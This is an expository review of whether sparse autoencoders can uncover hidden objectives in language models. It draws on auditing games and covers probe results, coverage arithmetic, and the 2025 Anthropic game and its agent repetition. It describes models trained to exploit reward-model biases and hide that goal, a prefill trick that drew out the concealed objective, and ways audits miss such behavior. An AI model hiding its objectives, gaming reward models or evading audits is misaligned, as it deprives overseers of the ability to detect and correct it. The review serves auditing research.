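# Finding hidden behaviors with incomplete sparse autoencoders: evidence from auditing games and case reports

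## Sparse autoencoders, what they miss, and what an audit is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. Each part, called a latent, responds to some kind of text, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology. Together the latents form a dictionary. One proposed use in safety work is to search the latents for signs of a hidden objective that an investigator suspects a model has. These dictionaries have gaps, however, and simpler methods usually do better when the investigator can name the concept beforehand. Whether a dictionary with gaps can still expose a hidden behavior is a separate question, which researchers have studied largely by training such behaviors into models on purpose and asking other people or models to find them.

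### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 numbers. Most SAEs take their input from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

Single entries in these vectors are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call these concepts features. If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector **x** is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and the task is to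 find these directions from many examples of **x**.

An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer vector **z** with one entry per latent, and the decoder uses **z** to rebuild the original:

$$
\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}
$$

The function σ sets most entries of **z** to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active. In the standard version, training minimizes

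$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right]
$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the activations of all the latents, and the constant λ sets how strongly training pushes them toward zero. Some later designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents for each token, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. As an example of scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the activation vector, and between 80 and 320 latents active per token.

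No term in the loss measures whether a latent matches a human concept. Researchers hope that making the reconstruction both accurate and sparse will align the latents with the directions the model uses.

After a sparse autoencoder is trained, another language model usually labels its latents. In the procedure Korznikov and colleagues followed, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The share of correct predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

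A latent can track a concept accurately and still have the wrong label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labeled as being about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

### How a dictionary can be incomplete

A dictionary is incomplete when it lacks a usable latent for some concept the model represents. This can happen in at least four ways, and each creates a different problem for someone investigating a model.

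In the simplest case, a concept has no latent at all. Templeton et al. (2026) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. But in the largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked.

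A latent may also exist but respond to only some instances of its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent seems to track words that start with S. It detects these words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of true cases caught). But the latent does not activate on the word "short". A different latent, for the word "short" itself, activates and also carries the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

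The sparsity constraint explains this. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with one active latent instead of two, without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a cruder exception, a latent for the phrase "living room" that did not respond to the French translation. In both cases the label looks sensible but does not show where the exceptions are.

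A latent can also mix several concepts. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions and trained SAEs on them. They gave each SAE only 4,096 latents because they think a real model always has more features than an SAE has latents. An SAE that is too small can lower its squared error by blending features that tend to occur together. When the researchers made the features more correlated, reconstruction improved but detection became slightly worse. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The benchmark's features are straight directions by construction, so the SAEs fell short even where the superposition hypothesis holds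 exactly.

Finally, the latents do not capture the difference between **x** and its reconstruction, so reading more labels will not recover that information. In one of the Gemma dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the reconstruction accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations. The remaining 15% could be noise or could include something an investigator needs, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

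### Detecting a concept that is known in advance

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which measured how much these gaps hurt the detection of one concept that matters to safety. The concept was harmful intent in a user's request, including requests that use a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals).

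The harmful examples in the training data came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples tested whether a detector still worked on different kinds of data. They came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that the training data did not contain.

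All the detectors were linear probes, which classify inputs using a weighted sum. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with nine billion parameters. The team scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A dense probe, which reads the whole activation vector, scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the changed data. A probe on the best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Further training of the SAEs on chat data helped, and in some cases brought the best single latent close to the dense probe, but still below it. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training data and do well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the changed data. Smith and colleagues had expected a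 probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to carry over better than a dense one, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training set.

They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction to test whether the reconstruction error contained information the probe needed. On the training data, the probe's AUROC was about 0.001 lower than with the original vector. On the changed data, it was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the one tuned on chat data. So the reconstruction had dropped information relevant to harmful intent, though this barely affected the probe on the training data.

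The team was unsure why the latents did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. The dictionary may also have missed the relevant directions or learned them poorly. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. The comparison also slightly favored the dense probe, because the team had first used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the two datasets. They nonetheless made basic SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

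Testing one concept gives little support for a general conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader study on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

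In practice, a researcher would choose whichever method did best on validation data, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. The team then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favor SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, for example by being in another language, plain logistic regression often generalized better.

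These results are good evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labeled examples are available, but weaker evidence about how many concepts a dictionary lacks. As Kantamneni and colleagues concede, even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, since a linear classifier can already learn a useful direction from labeled examples.

### How many true features a dictionary recovers

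Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether SAEs miss features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with the correct sparsity setting and 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature.

When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The three other designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, had a close match for 3 of the 3,200. The researchers then made some features common and most rare, as they appear to be in real models. All four designs now accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is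 a problem for finding hidden behaviors, because a behavior that is rare in the SAE's training text would probably depend on rare features.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. A recovery rate also depends on how researchers match learned directions to true ones, a point that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes about such tests in general. Korznikov and colleagues compare each true feature with its nearest latent, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main recovery measure pairs features and latents one to one, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. TopK's large lead may also be an artifact of the simple setup, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect, since they saw no comparable advantage on real activations.

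In experiments on real models, Korznikov and colleagues tested how much a readable label proves. They trained SAEs with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values, so that it could learn little about the model's own directions. The best of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent had to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts. The researchers call this a match, which slightly overstates the result, because across their repeated runs the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Still, the gaps are small enough that a clear label and a high score are weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model uses.

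Coverage also falls short outside language. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface. At a fairly lenient threshold, single entries of the raw vectors tracked 151 of 159 known categories, while SAE latents tracked 111 to 146, depending on the SAE. The researchers trained each SAE only once.

In each of these tests, the researchers noticed what the dictionary missed because they could check it against a list of boroughs, a labeled dataset or a set of features they had made themselves. An investigator looking for an unknown objective has nothing to check against. If a dictionary lacks concepts that people can check, it may well lack others that they cannot, possibly including the one the investigator is looking for. A suspicious latent gives the investigator a lead to test by other means. Finding nothing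 suspicious is much harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model has no hidden objective or that the dictionary has no latent for it.

### Audits, planted behaviors and auditing games

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has tendencies or objectives that its developers did not intend, including hidden behaviors, which the model does not disclose when asked. Audits of ordinary models are hard to grade because nobody knows for certain what there was to find. To make grading possible, researchers deliberately train a known hidden behavior, called a planted behavior, into a model. In an auditing game, auditors who don't know the planted behavior try to identify it using the model and a set of tools, which may include an SAE. The organizers can then check whether the auditors succeeded and compare the tools they used. But the organizers' choice of behavior and training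 method can make the planted behavior easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

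## The argument that a few salient features are enough

Most of the negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept. An auditor searching for a hidden behavior doesn't know which concept to look for. Several researchers have defended SAEs on this ground, arguing that an imperfect dictionary can still supply the one clue an auditor needs, which the auditor can then check by other means.

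### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, give the fullest version of this reply. They sort published results by the role the concept plays in the task. When researchers test whether a text mentions a basketball player, or try to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept is an input to the task, and SAEs have done badly. Besides the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, Peng and colleagues cite a 500-concept benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting these concepts, and prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at steering, or making a model's output include a chosen concept.

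In other tasks the concept is an output. In one of the two main examples, researchers train an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, and select the latents that best predict how much engagement a headline gets. A language model labels these latents, and each label becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic modeling or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The five people who wrote the position paper also developed this method, so this part of their evidence is not independent.

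The other example is a study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and a latent for "rabbit" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

Peng and colleagues explain the split as follows. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the original activations do, so someone training a classifier on labeled examples has no reason to prefer the reconstruction. But when nobody has named a concept to look for, an SAE can produce a list of candidates short enough to search, which a classifier cannot do.

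They add that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent for protests fails to activate on some headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss those headlines. But a researcher who uses the latent only to form a hypothesis can label every headline for protests by some other method and test the hypothesis on those labels, so the latent's errors don't affect the test.

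Smith and colleagues had a similar experience in the same project in which SAEs did poorly at detecting harmful intent. Among the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, so only the harmless set contained questions. They were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, short of reading the data by hand. Although they cut back their SAE research, they remained particularly excited about using SAEs for exploratory debugging of puzzling model behavior. They also argued that such debugging, or detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, may not require all of a model's true features, because a decent approximation could be enough.

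The argument about unreliable latents applies when a latent exists but misses some instances of its concept, and perhaps when a latent blends several concepts. It doesn't help when a concept has no latent, because the auditor then never gets a hypothesis to test, or when the reconstruction has lost information. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to this loss, which also reduces what an auditor can discover.

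The headline task also differs from an audit in two ways. First, a headline researcher can succeed by finding any concept that predicts engagement, so missing some matters little, whereas an auditor needs one of the few concepts that lead to a particular behavior. Second, the headline researcher can rank the latents by how well they predict measured engagement, but an auditor has no such measure because nobody has marked which responses serve a hidden objective. Peng and colleagues list auditing and safety among the promising uses of SAEs, but their examples do not include an auditing game.

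### Surfacing, identifying and explaining

Researchers use "discovery" for at least three achievements. Suppose a model that advises companies on purchases secretly favors one supplier. An auditor surfaces a lead by noticing that a latent labeled "loyalty" is active during ordinary purchasing questions. The auditor identifies the behavior by stating that the model favors this supplier and confirming it, for instance by swapping the supplier's name between two otherwise identical offers. An investigator who already has the biased advice explains the behavior by finding what inside the model produces it.

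Explaining a behavior is easier in one respect, because the biased advice narrows the search to the latents that are active when the model gives it. The rhyme study is an example of explaining, since anyone could see that the model rhymed and the researchers wanted to know how. The result counts as a discovery because nobody knew the mechanism beforehand, but it is weak evidence that an auditor could find a behavior that nobody had noticed. The question-mark latent is a better example of surfacing a lead, although Smith and colleagues had two labeled sets of prompts to compare, and the problem they found was in their data rather than in the model.

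### Five premises

Applied to hidden behaviors, the argument depends on five premises:

1. Coverage: the behavior involves several concepts, and the dictionary has a latent for at least one of them.
2. Ranking: that latent ranks high enough in the auditor's search for the auditor to read it.
3. Inference: the auditor can get from the latent to the right hypothesis and confirm it.
4. Advantage: other tools would not have found the behavior as cheaply.
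5. Resemblance: planted behaviors are similar enough to the behaviors people fear that results from auditing games carry over.

An audit that relies on an SAE for its clue works only if the SAE has a relevant feature, the search ranks that feature high enough to be noticed, and the auditor can infer the behavior from it. Even a successful audit can be weak evidence for using SAEs if a simpler tool would have worked, and its result may not carry over to other models if the planted behavior was unusually easy to find.

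### Coverage and ranking in numbers

Coverage looks like the safest premise, because a behavior that involves many concepts gives the dictionary many chances. In the supplier example, six concepts might be relevant: the supplier itself, purchasing, price comparison, persuasion, loyalty and concealment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dictionary has a usable latent for each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that it has at least one is

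$$
1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.98
$$

So a dictionary that lacks half of the relevant concepts would still contain at least one of them in 98% of cases. This is the strongest form of the claim that gaps don't matter much, and it assumes the gaps are independent.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the dictionary lacks all six concepts together. To keep the same average of 0.5, each concept must have a latent with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, in the other 70% of cases. The chance of at least one latent becomes

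$$
0.7 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.71)^6\right] \approx 0.70
$$

The average coverage has not changed, but the dictionary now covers none of the behavior's concepts in 30% of cases instead of 2%. Even if the behavior involved sixty concepts, the chance of covering at least one could not rise above 70%.

A dictionary could lack a whole cluster of related latents because of gaps in its training data. Smith and colleagues had trained SAEs for a chat model on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own chat responses. They suspected that these SAEs had failed to learn features specific to chat, which would fit the improvement they saw after training the SAEs on chat data. If a hidden behavior appears only in conversations, such a dictionary could lack most of the relevant latents. A whole cluster could also be missing because its features are rare.

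The best evidence on coverage would therefore come from many behaviors whose concepts researchers had listed in advance. They could count how many of these concepts have a latent and check whether the missing ones tend to belong to the same behaviors. Average coverage is not enough, as the two calculations show. A single successful audit is not enough either, because the auditor needed only one latent, and finding it doesn't show how many others the dictionary lacked.

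Ranking reduces the odds further. Go back to independent latents, each present with probability 0.5, and suppose that a latent that is present ranks among the top 20 in the auditor's search with probability 0.2. Each concept then has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of giving the auditor a latent to read, and the chance of reading at least one is

$$
1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47
$$

Rankings are unlikely to be independent either. If the auditor's test prompts never involve purchasing, all the relevant latents may stay inactive. If the search again has a 0.2 probability of ranking every available latent in the cluster highly, and otherwise ranks none of them highly, the chance that at least one ranks highly is only about 20%.

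Which latents the auditor reads also matters. A latent for purchasing would look normal in a conversation about purchasing. If only the latents for loyalty and concealment would raise suspicion, the chance that at least one of them is available is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, under the original assumptions, including independence.

These figures show how a dictionary can almost always contain a relevant feature while the auditor usually reads nothing useful. The drop from 98% to 47% came from ranking alone. None of the figures estimates how well real audits work.

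Some properties of SAEs make latents harder to rank well. Smith and colleagues found that two common designs produce latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. These could fill much of an auditor's short list if the auditor ranks latents by how often or how strongly they activate. The team was able to remove most of them by changing the training penalty, which made reconstruction slightly worse. The dictionaries in that experiment had about 131,000 latents, so an auditor who reads 20 sees a tiny fraction of them.

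To test ranking, researchers would need to report how the auditor searched, where the useful latent ranked and how many others the auditor read first. It would also help to know whether the auditor chose the search terms before or after forming a suspicion. An auditor who already suspects disloyal advice can easily search the labels for "loyalty", but that suspicion didn't come from the search.

### From a lead to the right hypothesis

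A relevant latent can still be hard to interpret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding unknown differences between two models. Both start from the models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. In the SAE method, a separate language model with an SAE reads the responses, the researchers select the latents whose activation frequency differs most between the two models' responses, and another model turns these latents into hypotheses. In the method without an SAE, a language model describes the differences within each pair of responses, and the researchers group similar descriptions and summarize each group.

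One model in the comparison had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis from the method without an SAE was that this model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". One hypothesis from the SAE method was that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Another was that it presented advice as an overly confident solution. When the researchers compared two versions of a Gemini model, the method without an SAE showed that one used more tables, while the SAE method showed that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. In each case the SAE had picked up a real difference, but the reader had to work out what it meant. That is easy for tables but would be harder for an unfamiliar objective.

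Auditing agents, which are language models with tools for investigating another model, also have trouble with this step. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent different tools and asked it to find planted behaviors. Some tools produced informative evidence when tested separately but did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and explain that the agent may use the tool too little, fail to distinguish useful evidence from noise, or see the right evidence but not form the right hypothesis. The rate at which a tool produces good leads can therefore overstate how often an audit succeeds. Evidence on inference has to come from complete audits, in which someone who doesn't know the answer starts from the latents and commits to a hypothesis.

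Confirming a hypothesis is also harder in an audit than in the headline task, where a researcher can label the headlines and check the engagement figures. A model that conceals a behavior may not show it in the auditor's tests, and until a test does show it, a suspicious label is only a lead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the same caution for crosscoders, a relative of SAEs trained on two models at once to find features that only one of them has. It presents these features as a first step that needs rigorous validation by various other methods.

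### Whether another tool would have done as well

A successful SAE audit cannot support the advantage premise unless it is compared with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on tasks that looked well suited to them. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. One of these was to train an ordinary probe and read the texts that activate it most, which Smith and colleagues concede might also have exposed their question-mark problem. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results misled the researchers at first, but the improvement disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative.

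Kempf and colleagues extend this pattern to a task in which the method must output the concept. Peng and colleagues had cited the SAE method for comparing models as a practical success. Kempf and colleagues tested an adapted version of it against a plain method on three pairs of models, and checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The two methods scored about equally on how often a hypothesis applied, how reliably it picked the right model and how interesting it was. Each also found things the other missed. Only the plain method reported that the model trained on financial advice gave far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496. The SAE method found patterns specific to finance, such as promoting aggressive growth strategies.

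This weakens the general claim that SAEs have an edge in discovery, but it doesn't settle whether they have one in audits. The SAE in that experiment analyzed only the models' responses, not their internal activations, so it could not have found anything the responses did not show, and neither could the competing method.

An SAE on the audited model's own activations might do better for that reason. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic argues that standard machine learning methods are usually better for problems people can easily observe in a model's inputs and outputs. He expects tools that read a model's internal computation to help more when the outputs are not informative. His clearest case is a model that behaves well on every test researchers can devise because it is waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave. Such a model might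 have to distinguish tests from real use, and this reasoning could be visible in its internal computation even when its responses look normal.

Many planted behaviors are easier to observe than that. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation. Marks also concedes that the 2025 auditing game, which he cites as a proof of concept, did not show interpretability to be the most effective way to win. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he proposes validating an insight about a model's internals by using it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. A looser test would be enough to support the advantage premise for SAEs in auditing. Auditors with an SAE would have to find behaviors that equally skilled auditors with the best other tools and the same budget did not.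 The budget should include the cost of training the SAE, which is large if no suitable one exists.

### What checking cannot reveal

Later checks protect an auditor from false leads. If the loyalty latent actually responds to customer loyalty programs, the test with swapped supplier names will show no bias and the auditor can drop the hypothesis. But these checks only test hypotheses the auditor already has, so they cannot reveal a relevant latent that is missing or ranked too low.

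Kempf and colleagues ran into this problem with a model whose training had led it to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. Neither method found the assumption, but both reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. The plain method also reported that the model made more factual errors. On the new prompts, the hypothesis about factual errors applied to 26.5% of the response pairs and identified the right model in 72% of those. The reported differences were real side effects of the training. The researchers could tell that both methods had missed the assumption only because they already knew about it. They note that their evaluation can assess only the differences a method reports, not those it misses.

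A miss matters most when an auditor wants to conclude that a model is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden behavior, and that later checks remove every false lead. If the search finds such a behavior 98% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to about 0.2%. If the search finds it only 47% of the time, the probability falls only to about 6%. The empty result looks the same to the auditor in both cases, so the auditor needs an estimate of how often the search misses to know how far the result lowers the probability.

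Auditing games can supply this estimate, but only if the resemblance premise holds, and Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They planted the same 14 behaviors by two methods. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents that describe the behavior, while transcript distillation trains it on conversations that demonstrate the behavior. The models trained on documents were easier to audit, and stronger training against confessing made the models harder to audit. Since the behaviors were the same, these differences came from the training. A miss rate measured on behaviors planted one way may therefore be wrong even for behaviors planted another way, let alone for behaviors that arose by accident.

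Researchers can test resemblance in part by varying the behavior, the planting method and the model's training in concealment, and checking whether SAE audits still work. They can also look for hidden behaviors in models where nobody planted one. A confirmed find would show that the method can work outside a game, but it would not give a miss rate, because nobody would know how many other behaviors the audit had missed.

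## The 2025 blind auditing game and its repetition by AI agents

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an auditing game with four teams and one planted objective. Three teams found the objective, and two of them had an SAE. In July, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had AI agents play the same game many times. How far these results support the argument for salient latents depends on what the teams and agents had access to and what text the SAE was trained on.

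### The model and its objective

The planted objective concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a second network, the reward model, scores the language model's answers by predicting how people would rate them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to a habit that users dislike, the language model can learn that habit. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that pursued high scores as a goal, doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly even when it knew that users would prefer something else. They called this objective "reward model sycophancy."

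To give the model something to exploit, the researchers invented 52 biases and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who later reused the model, explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the documents discuss a made-up paper from a University of Oxford group. This paper supposedly lists preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt users, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor's visit.

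The model learned about the biases from the documents. Marks and colleagues then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the five biases they had held back from this training. Since the biases were fictional, it could hardly have learned about these five anywhere except in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

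The same training taught the model to hide the objective. One of the 52 biases gave it a reason to do so, because reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to responses that admit that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behavior. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the original team also put a tag in front of each synthetic document during training, so that the model would not reveal its goal when someone sampled text from an empty prompt. According to Marks, when researchers asked the model what would explain its many quirks, it revealed the goal in only about 0.1 to 0.2% of its responses.

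### What the four teams could use

Each team had a fixed set of tools. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly review of safety papers, the two teams that could use SAEs quickly found latents related to reward model bias and uncovered the objective.

A third team had no SAE, but it had the training data and could sample from the model without the usual restrictions. It found the objective by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's response. The prefill imitated a private scratchpad and broke off after "I should remember not to mention", leaving the model to complete the sentence. The fourth team could use the model only through a regular API and did not find the objective.

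The comparison between the teams is better evidence about access in general than about SAEs. All three teams with more than ordinary access won, with or without an SAE. The third and fourth teams differed in both access to the training data and freedom to sample, so the fourth team's failure can't be attributed to either difference alone. With only one or two teams for each set of tools, a difference in skill or luck could also have changed the outcome.

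The two SAE victories also do not show how the auditors used the latents. An auditor can use latents to examine the model directly, by entering a prompt and looking at which latents are active while the model processes it. Like the original audit, the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues examines the latents active on the token that introduces the assistant's response. An auditor can also use a latent to search the training data, by running documents through the model and retrieving those that activate the latent most strongly. In that case the auditor uses the latent to find documents and gets the clue from them.

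These uses are hard to separate in practice. An auditor interprets a latent through the passages that activate it most, or through a label based on them. If those passages come from a collection that includes the planted documents, an auditor trying to read the model may instead be reading a description of the objective in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern about SAEs in the game. They suspect that an SAE may amount to a complicated form of "semantic search", which finds texts by meaning instead of by exact words, and that it retrieves the incriminating data.

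### A dictionary that had seen the planted documents

This concern is serious because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, the SAE in the original interpretability audit had been trained on the synthetic documents as well as on the audited model's own activations. Its training data therefore contained many examples of the concept the auditors needed to find.

The effect on coverage follows from how an SAE is trained. Take a feature with a direction of length one that is present with strength *s* in a fraction *p* of the training tokens, and assume that no existing latent captures any of it. Without a latent for this feature, the squared error on each of those tokens is higher by *s*². With a latent that activates at level *a*, the remaining error is (*s* − *a*)² and the sparsity penalty is λ*a*. The sum of the two is smallest when *a* = *s* − λ/2. Adding the latent then lowers the average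 loss by

$$
\Delta = p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2, \qquad s > \frac{\lambda}{2}
$$

A latent reduces the loss in proportion to how often its feature occurs. If two features are equally strong, but one occurs once in a thousand tokens and the other once in ten million, a latent for the common feature reduces the loss 10,000 times as much. A dictionary with a limited number of latents will therefore tend to represent common features. This calculation ignores overlap between features, but it agrees with the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

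Ordinary text rarely discusses how reward models can be biased and can't discuss the 52 invented biases, while the synthetic documents discuss little else. Including them in the SAE's training data raised *p* for this concept from almost nothing to a level that justified a latent. The researchers' choice of training data largely guaranteed that the coverage premise held in this game, so the two SAE victories are weak evidence of how often an ordinary dictionary would have such a latent.

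Even with 52 planted biases to find, the dictionary needed a latent for the idea that connects them, which is that reward models have known biases. A poor dictionary would probably have latents for several of the individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but a chocolate latent looks normal when the model is writing a dessert recipe. An auditor who noticed that the model put chocolate in everything would still have to find out why.

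A developer could reply that this was a fair test of an audit it might carry out. A company that audits its own model has the training data and can train an SAE on it without knowing which documents matter. Using the SAE to find a suspicious concept in a huge collection of text is then useful. This defense of the method is reasonable for behaviors that the training data describe in words.

It does not extend to objectives that no document describes. A model might learn to please its graders because doing so was rewarded, without reading that graders can be fooled. *AI Safety at the Frontier* similarly notes that methods based on the training data succeeded partly because the data contained the key information explicitly, which may not happen in real cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry particularly about concepts that appear rarely, or that a model pieces together from hints spread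 over many documents. Training the SAE on all the data might not produce a latent for those concepts.

### The same game played by AI agents

Human auditors can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to measure how much a tool helps. Bricken and colleagues dealt with both problems by building auditing agents, which can start from the same position any number of times. One of these, an investigator agent, could talk to the model, analyze data and use interpretability tools. In one example run, it used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this.

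A single run of the investigator solved the game 13% of the time under conditions the researchers considered realistic. The agent often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another agent loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

The increase does not mean that the agents became better at interpreting evidence. If single runs succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is

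$$
1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43
$$

So repetition alone could explain the higher rate, as long as the combining step selects a correct answer when a run produces one.

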